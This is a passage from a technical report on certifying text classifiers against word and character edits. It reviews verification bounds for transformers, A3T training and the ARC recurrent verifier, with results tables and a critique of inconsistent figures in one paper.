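Each plane touches the true surface on only one side. If x and y both lie in [0, 2], one lower plane is 0 everywhere, although the product is 4 at x = y = 2. A second lower plane, 2x + 2y − 4, is exact at that corner but gives −4 at x = y = 0, where the product is 0. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, combine the two. The maximum of the planes is exact at all four corners, but it isn't linear, and keeping both planes for every product would create too many cases. Since max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a), they instead apply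 existing linear bounds for ReLU. One version picks a plane by a simple rule. The other searches for the best combination with a standard optimiser and stops as soon as a proof succeeds. Across 1,400 verification tasks on ten sentiment classifiers, the new bounds were tighter than those of Shi and colleagues for most tasks but took some extra computing time.

*Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) uses zonotopes, which represent quantities in terms of shared unknowns so that related quantities can cancel. The verifier also uses the fact that softmax weights add up to 1, which plain interval bounds ignore. It certified distances 28 times larger on average than earlier methods. It also certified long texts in which every word may be replaced by any of its synonyms, where checking every combination would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long.

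Xu and colleagues' dynamic programme for synonyms also applies to transformers, and is the only method here that accounts for an edit budget.

| Verifier | What may change | Number of words |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | the embeddings at chosen positions, each by up to ε | fixed |
| Xu and colleagues | up to δ words, each to one of its synonyms | fixed |
| Bonaert and colleagues | embeddings by up to a set distance, or every word to any synonym | fixed |
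| Liu and colleagues | the embeddings at chosen positions, each by up to ε | fixed |

A distance ε covers a synonym only if the synonym's embedding lies within ε of the original word's. Exact verification is also possible for small networks that replace softmax with a piecewise linear function. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) does this for driving data, again with inputs of fixed size.

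Depth is a serious problem for all these bounds. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a test on a small four-layer transformer. Passing zonotope-type shapes through it layer by layer certified 12.5% of the queries at the third layer and none at the fourth, even for tiny changes to the input. An alternative that approximates all the earlier layers at once recovered the lost certificates, but it estimates its approximation error from 30 sampled points, which can miss the worst case.

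### Why ARC's recursion does not transfer directly

Insertions and deletions cause three problems in a transformer that do not arise in a plain recurrent network.

Attention by itself ignores word order, so many transformers add a position code to each embedding. If the j-th word of the original text ends up in position i of the edited text, its input to the network is tⱼ + pᵢ, where tⱼ is the word's embedding and pᵢ is the code for position i. Deleting "to" from "to the movie" changes the input for "the" from t₂ + p₂ to t₂ + p₁ and the input for "movie" from t₃ + p₃ to t₃ + p₂. This is the easiest problem to solve because ARC's table already tracks how many words the editor has written and read. The copying step can therefore use tⱼ + pᵢ, as Zhang and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper.

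Attention makes verification harder because the vector for each word depends on the rest of the text. In a transformer that reads in both directions, such as BERT, changing the last word can change the vector of the first word after a single attention layer. "To the movie" and "to the film" share the prefix "to the", but the network's results for that prefix differ, so the verifier cannot reuse them.

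Transformers that read from left to right, as most large language models do, avoid this problem. Each position attends only to itself and to earlier positions, so the keys and values for "to the" are the same whatever comes next. The software that runs these models already caches the keys and values. The remaining obstacle is that the cache grows with every word, whereas an LSTM's state has a fixed size.

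### Left-to-right transformers

For a single attention layer, Zhang and colleagues found a way to replace the cache with a state of fixed size. Take the query at the last position, and let sᵢ and vᵢ be the score and value at position i. Start with f₁ = v₁ and g₁ = s₁, then update:

- gᵢ = log(exp(gᵢ₋₁) + exp(sᵢ))
- fᵢ = σ(sᵢ − gᵢ₋₁) · vᵢ + σ(gᵢ₋₁ − sᵢ) · fᵢ₋₁

Here σ is the sigmoid function, fᵢ is the weighted average of the values so far, and gᵢ is the logarithm of the total unnormalised weight so far. In the earlier example with weights 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 and values 1, 2 and 4, f goes from 1 to 1.5 to 2.75, which matches the average in the table. The layer is now a recurrent network, so a verifier can join its states as ARC does.

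However, every score in this recurrence uses the same query. That is enough for a one-layer classifier that computes its output from the last position. A second layer uses the first layer's output at every position, and each output has its own query and recurrence. The state then grows with the text again, and their theorem covers only one layer.

For deeper left-to-right transformers, a verifier could put boxes around the cache. All strings in one entry of ARC's table have the same length, so the verifier can join their caches position by position. Applying the interval rules for attention to each new word would then give sound bounds for any number of layers. This is original analysis, and nobody appears to have tested it. The bounds would probably be loose, because after one possible deletion nearly every position in the cache could hold either of two neighbouring words. The joined boxes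 would therefore include texts in which one word appears twice and another is missing.

It may be better to keep one box for each original word, wherever it ends up. With up to two deletions, the j-th word can only end up in position j, j − 1 or j − 2, so its starting box covers only three position codes. A word that may be missing gets a lower bound of 0 in the softmax sum, as in the recurrent case. By induction over the layers, each box contains the word's true vector in every string where the word survives. This also works for transformers that read in both directions, and it develops a suggestion by Welbl and colleagues that deletion bounds could pass through BERT's attention layers. They expected difficulties because BERT is deep and splits words into pieces. This construction is also untested. Its main weakness is that it doesn't enforce the deletion budget in the attention layers,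 so the bounds allow every deletable word to be missing at once, or missing in one layer and present in the next.

For short texts, a simpler option is to run a fixed-length verifier once for each way of changing the length. The 26-word sentence from earlier sections has 11 stop words, so there are 67 ways to delete up to two of them. For each one, a budgeted method such as Xu and colleagues' can cover up to two synonym swaps in a single proof. This takes 67 proofs instead of 8,107 runs of the classifier, and the bounds don't have to mix texts of different lengths. The number of proofs grows roughly as the number of deletable words raised to the power of the deletion budget, so this won't work for long texts with large budgets.

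As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published method that deterministically bounds insertions or deletions anywhere in a text through a transformer with several layers. The closest results are narrower:

- The 2024 method by Zhang and colleagues handles length-changing rules, but only for one layer.
- *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs* gives an algorithm that can prove that a fixed text makes a transformer ignore anything that follows it, up to a set length. This covers insertions of any content, but only at the end of the text, and the experiments use a single-layer transformer.
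- The deterministic edit-distance method of Abad Rocamora and colleagues works by limiting how much each edit can change the output. According to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), it applies to convolutional classifiers. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial from October, still describes it as a first step in bringing this kind of certificate to language.

Randomised smoothing does certify edit distance, as in *AdaptDel* (2025), but its guarantees are statistical.

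## Searching some edits and bounding the others during training

Ordinary training does not optimize a network for narrow interval bounds, so a verifier often fails even on sentences where no allowed edit could change the label. Certified training adds the bounds to the training objective, but it needs a sound bound for every allowed edit, and the dilated hull covers only length-preserving rules. For specifications that also allow insertions and deletions, A3T is a compromise that bounds some of the edits and searches through the others.

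### Training against the bounds

A network learns by adjusting its weights to lower a loss, which is a number that grows as the correct label's score falls behind the others. With two labels, the usual loss is log(1 + exp(−m)), where m is the correct label's score minus the other label's score. Certified training also computes this loss from the most pessimistic scores that the bounds allow, which are the lower bound for the correct label and the upper bound for every other label. Huang and colleagues minimise a weighted sum of the two:

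L = κ × (loss on the actual scores) + (1 − κ) × (loss on the pessimistic scores).

The toy classifier from the first section gives the review "movie" a positive score of 2 and a negative score of 0, so its ordinary loss is log(1 + exp(−2)) ≈ 0.13. Interval arithmetic gave a positive score of at least 1 and a negative score of at most 3, so the pessimistic loss is log(1 + exp(2)) ≈ 2.13. With κ = 1, the training loss is 0.13. With κ = 0.25, it is about 1.63, mostly because the bounds are loose.

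The bounds depend on the weights, so gradient descent can lower the pessimistic loss either by raising the correct label's score or by narrowing the intervals. A layer with weights W turns an interval radius r into |W|r, so training can narrow the output interval by shrinking the weights that multiply uncertain inputs.

Huang and colleagues start with κ = 1 and lower it steadily to 0.25, a schedule they found effective. It probably helps because an untrained network's bounds are so wide that they would interfere with learning the task.

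Certified training minimizes the pessimistic loss, which is an upper bound on the loss of every allowed string. Adversarial training instead minimizes a lower bound on the worst-case loss. It runs an attack on each training text and trains on the most harmful string the attack finds, whose loss can be far below the true worst case.

HotFlip, the attack in these experiments, falls short because it relies on estimates. To score an edit that replaces symbol a with symbol b, it multiplies the change in embedding by the gradient of the loss at that position. One forward and one backward pass are enough to score every edit individually, and beam search then combines edits. The estimate treats the loss as linear in the embedding. If a network contains the neuron ReLU(x − 1) and x is 0, the gradient there is zero, so HotFlip predicts that raising x to 3 will have no effect through this neuron, although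 the neuron's output rises from 0 to 2.

### How far HotFlip falls short

Huang and colleagues compared four ways of training a shallow convolutional network. Normal training used only the original texts, data augmentation added a randomly edited version of each text, adversarial training added an edited version found by HotFlip, and certified training used IBP. The perturbation spaces were small enough to enumerate, so the researchers could measure exhaustive accuracy as well as HotFlip accuracy. Normal accuracy is the share of unedited test texts that a network classifies correctly.

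| Training | SST characters, 3 typos: normal | HotFlip | Exhaustive | SST words, 3 synonyms: exhaustive | AG News characters, 2 typos: exhaustive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% | 69.8% | 65.1% |
| Data augmentation | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% | 71.6% | 72.0% |
| Adversarial (HotFlip) | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Certified (IBP) | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 76.5% | 87.1% |

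On character-level SST, adversarial training scored slightly higher than IBP training under the HotFlip attack, but much lower when all strings within the edit budget were enumerated. For almost half of all test sentences, the adversarially trained network was correct under HotFlip but misclassified some other string within the budget. The IBP-trained network scored 73.1% under both tests, only 1.1 points below its normal accuracy.

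That robustness came with a 5.6-point drop in normal accuracy compared with normal training. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the size of the space. Synonym swaps produce much smaller spaces, so there are fewer strings that HotFlip can miss. With these swaps, IBP training beat adversarial training by only 1.9 points in exhaustive accuracy, and its normal accuracy was 81.7% against 85.0%. On AG News the gain was 5.5 points, and normal accuracy fell from 90.5% to 87.6%.

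### The A3T algorithm

Once a particular deletion has happened, the text has a definite length, and the remaining substitutions can't change it. Zhang and colleagues built A3T on this fact. For each training text x, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Split the specification into two parts: S_aug, the rules to search, and S_abs, the rules to bound.
2. Search the strings that S_aug can produce from x, and keep the k strings with the highest loss. The experiments use k = 2.
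3. Around each of these strings, build the dilated hull for the rules in S_abs, and propagate it through the network to get a pessimistic loss.
4. Take the largest of the k pessimistic losses.
5. Adjust the weights to lower (1 − λ) × (loss on x) + λ × (the loss from step 4), where λ rises linearly during training.

Step 2 has two versions. A3T(HotFlip) uses the gradient-guided attack, and A3T(search) tries every string that S_aug allows. A3T becomes a form of adversarial training if S_abs is empty and certified training if S_aug is empty.

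When search and bounding are combined, the loss in step 4 is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the true worst-case loss. As an example with made-up losses, take the text "to the movie", a searched rule that deletes "to" or "the" at most once, and a bounded rule that may change "movie" to "film".

| String from the search | Its own loss | True worst loss with "movie" or "film" | Interval bound |
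|---|---|---|---|
| to the movie | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| the movie | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| to movie | 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.4 |

The true worst loss is 1.1, for "to film". With k = 2, A3T looks at every deletion but ranks the strings by loss before considering the synonym. It therefore keeps the top two, "to the movie" and "the movie", and returns 0.8, which is too low. With k = 3 it would return 1.4, which is too high. HotFlip can add further error by ranking the strings wrongly.

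A low A3T loss therefore proves nothing about the strings that the search left out, and training with A3T doesn't produce a certificate.

The algorithm could work as a verifier if k were large enough to include every string that S_aug can produce. The hulls would then cover the whole perturbation space, provided the bounded rules match single symbols regardless of context, as they do in these experiments. The 26-word sentence with 11 stop words would need 67 hulls, one for each way to delete up to two stop words. This is original analysis, and the approach is the convolutional counterpart of the fixed-length proofs suggested for transformers in the previous section.

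### Between a lower and an upper bound

Outside text, work on certified training has also moved towards losses that lie between the two bounds. In these settings the allowed change is usually a small shift in every input number. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes "expressive losses", which interpolate between the loss that an attack finds and the loss that a verifier bounds. One simple form is

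(1 − α) × (attack loss) + α × (bound on the loss),

with α between 0 and 1. The training objective is then no longer sound, but the trained networks do well. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) reports that the ability to cover the whole range between the bounds proved crucial to performance. IBP usually supplies the upper end. According to *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026), methods built on it currently give the best results, even though its bounds are relatively loose.

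An unsound training loss doesn't make later certificates unsound, because a separate verifier checks the finished network. A3T differs from these methods mainly in assigning each edit rule to one of the two approaches instead of averaging two losses. Zhang writes in *Robustness of Deep Learning Model Inference* that SABR, a later training method, adopted A3T's idea of decomposition. SABR uses an attack to choose a small box inside the allowed region and computes interval bounds for that box only.

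### Seven rules and two datasets

Zhang and colleagues tested A3T on AG News, which has four news topics and 7,600 test articles, and on SST2, which has 1,821 test sentences. All the networks are small. The AG News network takes up to 300 lower-case characters, slides a ten-character window over them, averages the results in groups and passes the averages through two hidden layers. The SST2 networks take either characters or words as input, use windows of five symbols and have no hidden layers after the averaging.

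The experiments use seven rules. A3T searches over five of them: swapping adjacent characters, deleting a character, inserting a keyboard neighbour after a character, deleting a stop word and duplicating a word. It bounds the other two, which replace a character with a keyboard neighbour or a word with its closest synonym. The hull could also cover swaps, since they preserve length, but Zhang and colleagues assigned them to the search. They chose the split by hand and treat it as a setting to tune.

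The need to enumerate edited strings limited the tests. On AG News, each rule has a budget of two, but swaps are restricted to the first 35 characters, and deletions and insertions to the first 30. The character-level rules on SST2 can apply anywhere, but each has a budget of one. The word-level rules have budgets of two and apply to the whole sentence.

The next table gives exhaustive accuracy for five training methods. Random training adds a randomly edited text, and HotFlip training adds the texts that HotFlip finds.

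| Allowed edits | Normal | Random | HotFlip | A3T (HotFlip) | A3T (search) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AG News, characters** | | | | | |
| swaps + substitutions | 60.1% | 68.2% | 84.9% | 86.4% | 86.8% |
| deletions + substitutions | 62.5% | 69.4% | 82.7% | 85.7% | 86.2% |
| insertions + substitutions | 59.0% | 69.7% | 82.6% | 85.5% | 86.5% |
| **SST2, words** | | | | | |
| stop-word deletions + synonyms | 64.4% | 66.0% | 68.3% | 70.2% | 71.2% |
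| stop-word deletions + duplications (label in doubt) | 47.9% | 49.7% | 56.0% | 57.7% | 62.7% |
| stop-word deletions + duplications + synonyms | 42.4% | 46.2% | 51.0% | 55.1% | 59.8% |
| **SST2, characters** | | | | | |
| swaps + substitutions | 23.0% | 28.2% | 34.8% | 35.2% | 48.7% (perhaps 38.7%) |
| deletions + substitutions | 25.8% | 29.3% | 38.0% | 32.9% | 44.8% |
| insertions + substitutions | 24.4% | 33.8% | 33.4% | 44.7% | 55.2% |

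A3T(search) has the highest figure in every row. On AG News, its exhaustive accuracy is within 1.5 points of its normal accuracy, which is close to the 87.5% that normal training reaches. However, these figures cover only typos in the opening characters, and a network can reduce their effect by relying on the rest of the article.

Character-level SST2 is much harder. Normal training reaches 77.0% accuracy on unedited sentences, but one deletion and one substitution are enough to reduce it to 25.8%. A3T(search) raises accuracy under these edits to 44.8%, with a normal accuracy of 72.5%. Even for this network, the best here, the edits can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one on more than a quarter of the test sentences.

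A3T's results on SST2 character edits also depend heavily on the search method. When A3T searches with HotFlip instead of enumeration, it scores 32.9% on deletions, below the 38.0% for plain HotFlip training. Switching A3T to enumeration adds about 12 points for deletions and 10.5 for insertions, while on AG News it adds at most one point.

HotFlip accuracy alone would not have shown much of this. For insertions on SST2, HotFlip training scores 70.4% against the HotFlip attack and random training 57.0%, but both score about 33% under enumeration. A3T(search) scores 65.0% against the attack, less than HotFlip training, but 55.2% under enumeration.

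The one-point gain from enumeration in the first SST2 word row could easily be chance, unlike the 10-point gains on characters. One point on SST2 is about 18 sentences, and the tables give one figure per method with no spread across training runs.

### Budgets beyond the training budget

Zhang and colleagues then kept the word-level networks fixed and raised the budgets above two, the value used in training. The conference version of their paper gives the exhaustive accuracy at each budget.

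The A3T networks lost little accuracy as the budget for synonym substitutions, which are bounded during training, increased. With up to two stop-word deletions, raising the synonym budget from one to four lowered accuracy from 68.4% to 62.9% for normal training and from 71.0% to 66.8% for HotFlip training, but only from 72.4% to 71.0% for A3T(search). Raising the stop-word deletion budget from one to four had little effect on any method, lowering accuracy by 2.2 points for normal training and 1.1 points for A3T(search).

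Duplications, a searched rule, did more damage. As their budget rose from one to four, exhaustive accuracy fell as follows:

| Training | 1 duplication | 4 duplications | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 57.2% | 38.7% | 18.6 |
| HotFlip | 64.8% | 47.3% | 17.5 |
| A3T (HotFlip) | 66.2% | 48.8% | 17.4 |
| A3T (search) | 68.3% | 56.9% | 11.4 |

Bounding the other rule gave A3T(HotFlip) no advantage here over HotFlip training, since both fell by about the same amount. Enumerating the duplications during training did help. This fits the algorithm's design, because the hull covers every combination of synonyms around the chosen strings, while the searched rules contribute only two strings per text.

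These figures also explain the doubtful label in the results table. At a budget of two, the duplication test gives 47.9%, 49.7%, 56.0%, 57.7% and 62.7% for the five methods, exactly as in the doubtful row. Zhang and colleagues label the row as stop-word deletions plus duplications but describe the test as duplications plus synonyms, which is probably correct. If the row's label were right, A3T would search the edits from both rules and have none left to bound. Accuracy in the test also falls as the second rule's budget grows, much as it does for synonyms elsewhere and faster than it does for stop-word deletions.

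### Bounding every edit

Swaps plus substitutions is the only specification in these experiments where every rule preserves length, so Zhang and colleagues could also train on it with bounds alone. On AG News this worked as well as A3T, with an exhaustive accuracy of 86.9% against 86.4% for A3T(HotFlip) and 86.8% for A3T(search). On character-level SST2, which has only two labels, training with bounds alone gave an exhaustive accuracy of 47.0% and a normal accuracy of 58.8%, while the A3T networks had normal accuracies of 73.6% and 70.2%.

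Zhang and colleagues attribute the fall to over-approximation. The prefix limit may explain why over-approximation did so little harm on AG News. A 300-character article has 291 windows of ten characters, and only 35 of them overlap the first 35 characters. The other 256 have exact values. In an SST2 sentence every window can change, and after the first layer the interval bounds allow them all to change at once. This explanation is this report's own analysis, and nobody has tested it by training on AG News without the prefix limit.

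Zhang and colleagues' comparison of exhaustive accuracy on SST2 doesn't match their table. They write that 47.0% is much lower than the figures for both versions of A3T, but the table gives those figures as 35.2% and 48.7%. The table also lists a gain of 15.7 points for A3T(search) over normal training, which scored 23.0%. That would put A3T(search) at 38.7%, not 48.7%.

The paper's averages also support 38.7%. Zhang and colleagues report that A3T(search) beats normal training by 20.3 points on average, random training by 14.6 and HotFlip training by 6.7. Recomputing the averages over all nine specifications reproduces these numbers with 38.7%, but gives 21.4, 15.7 and 7.8 with 48.7%. Both the September 2020 revision and the conference copy contain the discrepancy.

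Correcting the table to 38.7% makes the sentence about 47.0% even harder to explain, because training with bounds alone would then beat both versions of A3T by at least eight points. The sentence would make sense if 47.0% were a misprint for a number between 23.0% and 35.2%, since Zhang and colleagues also write that training with bounds alone did better than normal training. The paper alone doesn't show which number is wrong.

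This matters for one of the paper's main conclusions, that A3T produces more robust networks than abstraction does. The two methods tie on AG News, and the SST2 figures contradict the conclusion unless 47.0% is wrong. The evidence is much clearer for A3T's advantage in normal accuracy on SST2 and for its advantage over normal, random and HotFlip training. Those comparisons hold with either 38.7% or 48.7%.

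### How far enumeration can go

Enumerating every edited string can prove that the classifier is robust to the edits, without the looseness of interval bounds. If the classifier mislabels a string, enumeration also identifies that string, which a failed interval proof doesn't.

The number of edited strings limits exhaustive checking. If each character has one keyboard neighbour, up to two deletions and two substitutions within a 30-character prefix give about 190,000 combinations. Checking them all for 7,600 test articles would take up to 1.4 billion runs of the network for each trained model.

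Enumeration is more practical for word-level rules. Huang and colleagues enumerated up to five synonym swaps on SST, and Zhang and colleagues count at most 68,002 strings for a 56-word sentence with up to four stop-word deletions and two synonym swaps. For 300 characters, Zhang and colleagues give 7,499,469 strings for up to four deletions and two substitutions, but over 20 billion for four deletions and one substitution. These two counts can't both be right as labelled, because the larger budget includes every string that the smaller one allows.

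Exhaustive accuracy is also an average over a test set. A network with 86.8% exhaustive accuracy on AG News has no guarantee on a new article unless someone enumerates that article's edited strings. The figure also does not cover typos after the 35th character. The A3T networks' training loss is not a bound, so the only evidence beyond the enumerable budgets would come from attacks, and the HotFlip results on SST2 show how misleading attacks can be. A guarantee at those larger budgets needs a sound bound that covers the length-changing rules too, which Zhang and colleagues obtained a year later by training recurrent networks on ARC's bounds.

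## How much the recurrent verifier certifies in experiments

Zhang and colleagues trained recurrent networks with ARC's bounds and presented the results at EMNLP in November 2021. They trained an ordinary LSTM and a bidirectional LSTM on SST2 sentences, and a tree LSTM on the five-label SST data, which comes with parse trees. To compare ARC with earlier methods for synonyms, they also trained bidirectional LSTMs on IMDB film reviews, which can run to hundreds of words.

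The main experiments use three rules: delete a stop word, duplicate any word, and replace a word with a synonym. Each specification combines two of these rules and allows each to be applied up to twice. For every network, Zhang and colleagues report normal, HotFlip, certified and exhaustive accuracy. A sentence counts toward HotFlip accuracy only if the network correctly classifies both the original and the five most harmful strings that the attack finds.

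### The training schedule

As in other certified training, the loss combines the ordinary loss with a bound on the worst-case loss, here computed with ARC. The weight on the bound and the reach of the synonym sets start at zero. For the LSTMs on SST2, they rise over 16 epochs (passes through the training data) and stay at their maximum for another eight. Zhang and colleagues tuned the maximum weight between 0.5 and 1.0 for ordinary and bidirectional LSTMs, but only between 0.05 and 0.10 for tree LSTMs.

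Jia and colleagues had tested a similar schedule in 2019. Their LSTM reached 62.5% certified accuracy on 1,000 IMDB development reviews when the interval width and the weight both rose gradually. Using full-width intervals from the start while the weight still rose cut this to 43.7%. But fixing both from the start gave 62.0%, so a gradual schedule isn't essential. Each epoch of their certified training took two to four times as long as an ordinary one.

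### Certified accuracy under two rules

The table gives the results for the ordinary LSTM, with the same three baselines as in the A3T experiments.

| Training | Normal | HotFlip | Certified | Exhaustive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Deletions + synonyms** | | | | |
| Normal | 84.6% | 71.9% | 4.6% | 68.9% |
| Random edits | 84.0% | 77.0% | 5.5% | 74.4% |
| HotFlip | 84.0% | 78.7% | 4.3% | 74.6% |
| ARC | 82.5% | 77.8% | 72.5% | 77.0% |
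| **Duplications + synonyms** | | | | |
| Normal | 84.6% | 64.0% | 0.5% | 55.1% |
| Random edits | 84.7% | 70.2% | 0.3% | 61.5% |
| HotFlip | 82.5% | 75.9% | 0.0% | 62.0% |
| ARC | 80.2% | 70.0% | 55.4% | 64.0% |
| **Deletions + duplications** | | | | |
| Normal | 84.6% | 73.7% | 1.2% | 65.2% |
| Random edits | 84.5% | 75.4% | 0.4% | 68.3% |
| HotFlip | 84.4% | 80.6% | 0.0% | 68.7% |
| ARC | 82.6% | 78.6% | 69.4% | 74.6% |

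Normally trained networks were robust on 55% to 69% of test sentences, but ARC could prove this for at most 4.6%. For networks trained on ARC's bounds, it could prove robustness on 55% to 73% of test sentences, or 87% to 94% of those on which the networks were actually robust. This training lowered accuracy on unedited sentences by 2.0 to 4.4 percentage points.

Training on edited strings made the networks more robust but no easier to verify. When the specification included duplications, ARC certified none of the test sentences for the HotFlip-trained LSTM.

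HotFlip training also produced the highest HotFlip accuracy under every specification, although ARC-trained networks had higher exhaustive accuracy. In the most extreme case, the HotFlip-trained bidirectional LSTM with deletions and duplications had 79.1% HotFlip accuracy but 55.7% exhaustive accuracy, almost ten points below normal training.

The next table compares normal and ARC training for the other two architectures. Each cell gives certified accuracy first and exhaustive accuracy second.

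| Specification | Bidirectional, normal | Bidirectional, ARC | Tree, normal | Tree, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deletions + synonyms | 8.2 / 68.0% | 70.9 / 77.5% | 4.1 / 33.8% | 30.9 / 41.9% |
| duplications + synonyms | 2.1 / 56.1% | 59.8 / 66.4% | 0.0 / 17.9% | 17.1 / 37.6% |
| deletions + duplications | 6.4 / 65.5% | 66.2 / 71.8% | 0.0 / 25.7% | 19.2 / 40.0% |

The bidirectional LSTM's results resemble those of the ordinary LSTM. The tree LSTM reaches only 50.3% normal accuracy even with normal training, because the task has five labels. ARC training more than doubled its exhaustive accuracy under duplications and synonyms, but left gaps of 11 to 21 points between certified and exhaustive accuracy. The small training weight on the bound probably contributed to these gaps. A proof also has to separate the correct label from four others instead of one.

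The film-review specification, with its five narrower rules, was the easiest to certify. After ARC training, ARC proved robustness for 74.2% of sentences, compared with an exhaustive accuracy of 77.1%. Even the normally trained LSTM reached 21.0% certified accuracy, probably because four of the rules can each apply only once and match few places in a sentence.

Zhang and colleagues give one figure per method, with no spread across training runs. ARC's two-point lead over HotFlip training in exhaustive accuracy on duplications and synonyms amounts to about 36 sentences, so it could be partly chance. The differences in certified accuracy are far too large to be due to chance.

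### Larger budgets

To test the bounds on larger perturbation spaces, Zhang and colleagues took the LSTM they had trained with budgets of two for duplications and synonyms and changed both budgets at test time.

| Budget for each rule | Certified | Exhaustive | HotFlip | Gap between exhaustive and certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.7% | 67.3% | 71.2% | 3.6 points |
| 2 | 55.4% | 64.0% | 70.0% | 8.6 points |
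| 3 | 49.5% | 61.9% | 68.9% | 12.4 points |
| 4 | 45.0% | not computed | 67.9% | |
| 5 | 41.7% | not computed | 67.6% | |

As the edit budget rose from one to three, certified accuracy fell by 14.2 points and exhaustive accuracy by 5.4, so most of the drop in certified accuracy came from looser bounds rather than more mistakes by the network. Budgets above three allowed too many strings to enumerate. At a budget of five, the largest perturbation space in the test set has about 10 billion strings, and exhaustive accuracy could be anywhere from 41.7% to 67.6%.

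These gaps are probably somewhat too large because of the error in ARC's original duplication code. Zhang's correction shrinks the gap at a budget of two from 8.6 points to 5.3, and it may also affect the other rows.

How much the gap widens with the budget seems to depend on the rule. For an LSTM trained on stop-word deletions and synonyms, the gaps at budgets of one, two and three were 2.4, 4.5 and 3.8 points. Duplications bring more possible states into ARC's joins because they can happen at any word, whereas a sentence has only so many stop words to delete.

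Certifying the whole SST2 test set took 3.6 minutes on average on one V100 graphics card, or about 0.12 seconds per sentence. Enumerating 10 billion strings for one sentence would take nearly three hours at a million classifier runs per second. Zhang and colleagues achieved the 3.6 minutes with code they optimised for the three word rules. Their general version accepts any rule in the language but is slower, and they used it only for the film-review specification.

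### Comparison with A3T

Zhang and colleagues compared ARC-trained LSTMs with the convolutional networks from A3T(HotFlip). ARC's exhaustive accuracy was 6.8 points higher on deletions and synonyms (77.0% against 70.2%) and 6.3 points higher on duplications and synonyms (64.0% against 57.7%). They write that ARC also beats the version of A3T that searches by enumeration, but they don't give its figures. The A3T paper reports 71.2% and 62.7% for that version, which reduces ARC's lead to 5.8 points on the first specification and 1.3 on the second.

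The two methods also start from different architectures. Under duplications and synonyms, a normally trained LSTM has 55.1% exhaustive accuracy, compared with 47.9% for a normally trained convolutional network. ARC training raised the LSTM's accuracy by 8.9 points, and A3T(search) raised the convolutional network's by 14.8. On deletions and synonyms, ARC added more (8.1 points against 6.8). These results therefore don't show that training on ARC's bounds always adds more robustness than A3T. ARC's clearer advantage is that it can certify the network afterwards, for any text, while A3T has to enumerate the strings.

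The comparison also resolves the doubtful row in the A3T results, because the ARC paper lists the same 57.7% under duplications and synonyms. The comparison omits deletions plus duplications, where A3T would have nothing to bound.

### Comparison with methods for synonyms

The convolutional network of Huang and colleagues is a useful test of tightness because it is about as robust as the ARC-trained LSTM. With up to three synonym swaps on SST2, its exhaustive accuracy was 76.5%, and the LSTM's was 77.9%. But interval bounds certified only 44.5% of sentences for the convolutional network, while ARC certified 73.3% for the LSTM. One likely reason is that the interval bounds use a dilated hull, which stretches every edit by a factor of three at this budget, while ARC counts the swaps as it moves through the sentence.

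On IMDB, Zhang and colleagues compared bidirectional LSTMs trained with three methods. One was CertSub, their name for Jia and colleagues' 2019 method, which trains against unlimited synonym substitution. Another was ASCC, which encloses each word's synonyms in a convex hull and uses gradients to search the hull for harmful points. They used ARC to compute the certified figures for all three.

| Swaps allowed | Training | Exhaustive | Certified | Normal |
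|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CertSub | 71.0% | 67.0% | 76.8% |
| 1 | ASCC | 81.5% | 0.0% | 82.8% |
| 1 | ARC | 82.6% | 77.8% | 87.7% |
| 2 | CertSub | 68.3% | 64.8% | 76.8% |
| 2 | ASCC | 80.8% | 0.0% | 82.8% |
| 2 | ARC | 78.2% | 71.0% | 86.3% |

ARC did better than CertSub on every measure, but the comparison favours ARC because Zhang and colleagues trained a separate ARC network for each budget, while the CertSub network was trained for every word changing at once. That training helps at large budgets. The LSTM in Jia and colleagues' own tests had a certified accuracy of 63.0% with no limit on swaps. ARC's certified accuracy fell by 6.8 points from one swap to two, and Zhang and colleagues report no IMDB results for more than two swaps.

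ASCC beat ARC by 2.6 points in exhaustive accuracy at two swaps, using the same network as for one swap. Zhang and colleagues kept ASCC's word embeddings fixed, which may have hurt its results, since ASCC normally adjusts them during training. However, ARC certified none of the reviews for the ASCC network, so anyone with a new review would have to enumerate its synonym swaps to know whether the network is robust on it.

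### Searching one rule and bounding the other

A3T's idea of searching some edits and bounding the rest also works with ARC. Zhang and colleagues trained LSTMs by bounding the edits from one of two rules and enumerating the edits from the other to find harmful strings. ARC then verified the trained networks against both rules.

| Rules bounded in training | Normal | Certified | Exhaustive |
|---|---|---|---|
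| **Deletions + synonyms** | | | |
| deletions only | 83.2% | 15.1% | 68.6% |
| synonyms only | 81.4% | 71.1% | 75.8% |
| both | 82.5% | 72.5% | 77.0% |
| **Duplications + synonyms** | | | |
| duplications only | 82.6% | 15.9% | 66.7% |
| synonyms only | 83.0% | 48.8% | 65.4% |
| both | 80.2% | 55.4% | 64.0% |

Bounding synonyms during training matters most for certified accuracy. When training left synonyms to the search, ARC could certify only about 15% of sentences. When training bounded synonyms and left deletions to the search, certified accuracy was within 1.4 points of full ARC training. Synonyms are probably harder because each one adds an interval around several embeddings, and the network has to learn to narrow the interval's effect. A deletion adds no new embedding, and any looseness in its bound comes from joining states that the network could already reach.

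For duplications and synonyms, both mixed methods beat full ARC training in exhaustive accuracy, and by at least two points in normal accuracy. They still led in exhaustive accuracy when Zhang and colleagues set both budgets to one or to three. With both budgets at three, the network trained with bounds on duplications only reached 64.9% exhaustive accuracy, against 61.9% for full ARC training, but its certified accuracy was 12.7%, against 49.5%. Full training on the bounds therefore made the networks easier to verify but somewhat less robust.

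### Memory over longer texts

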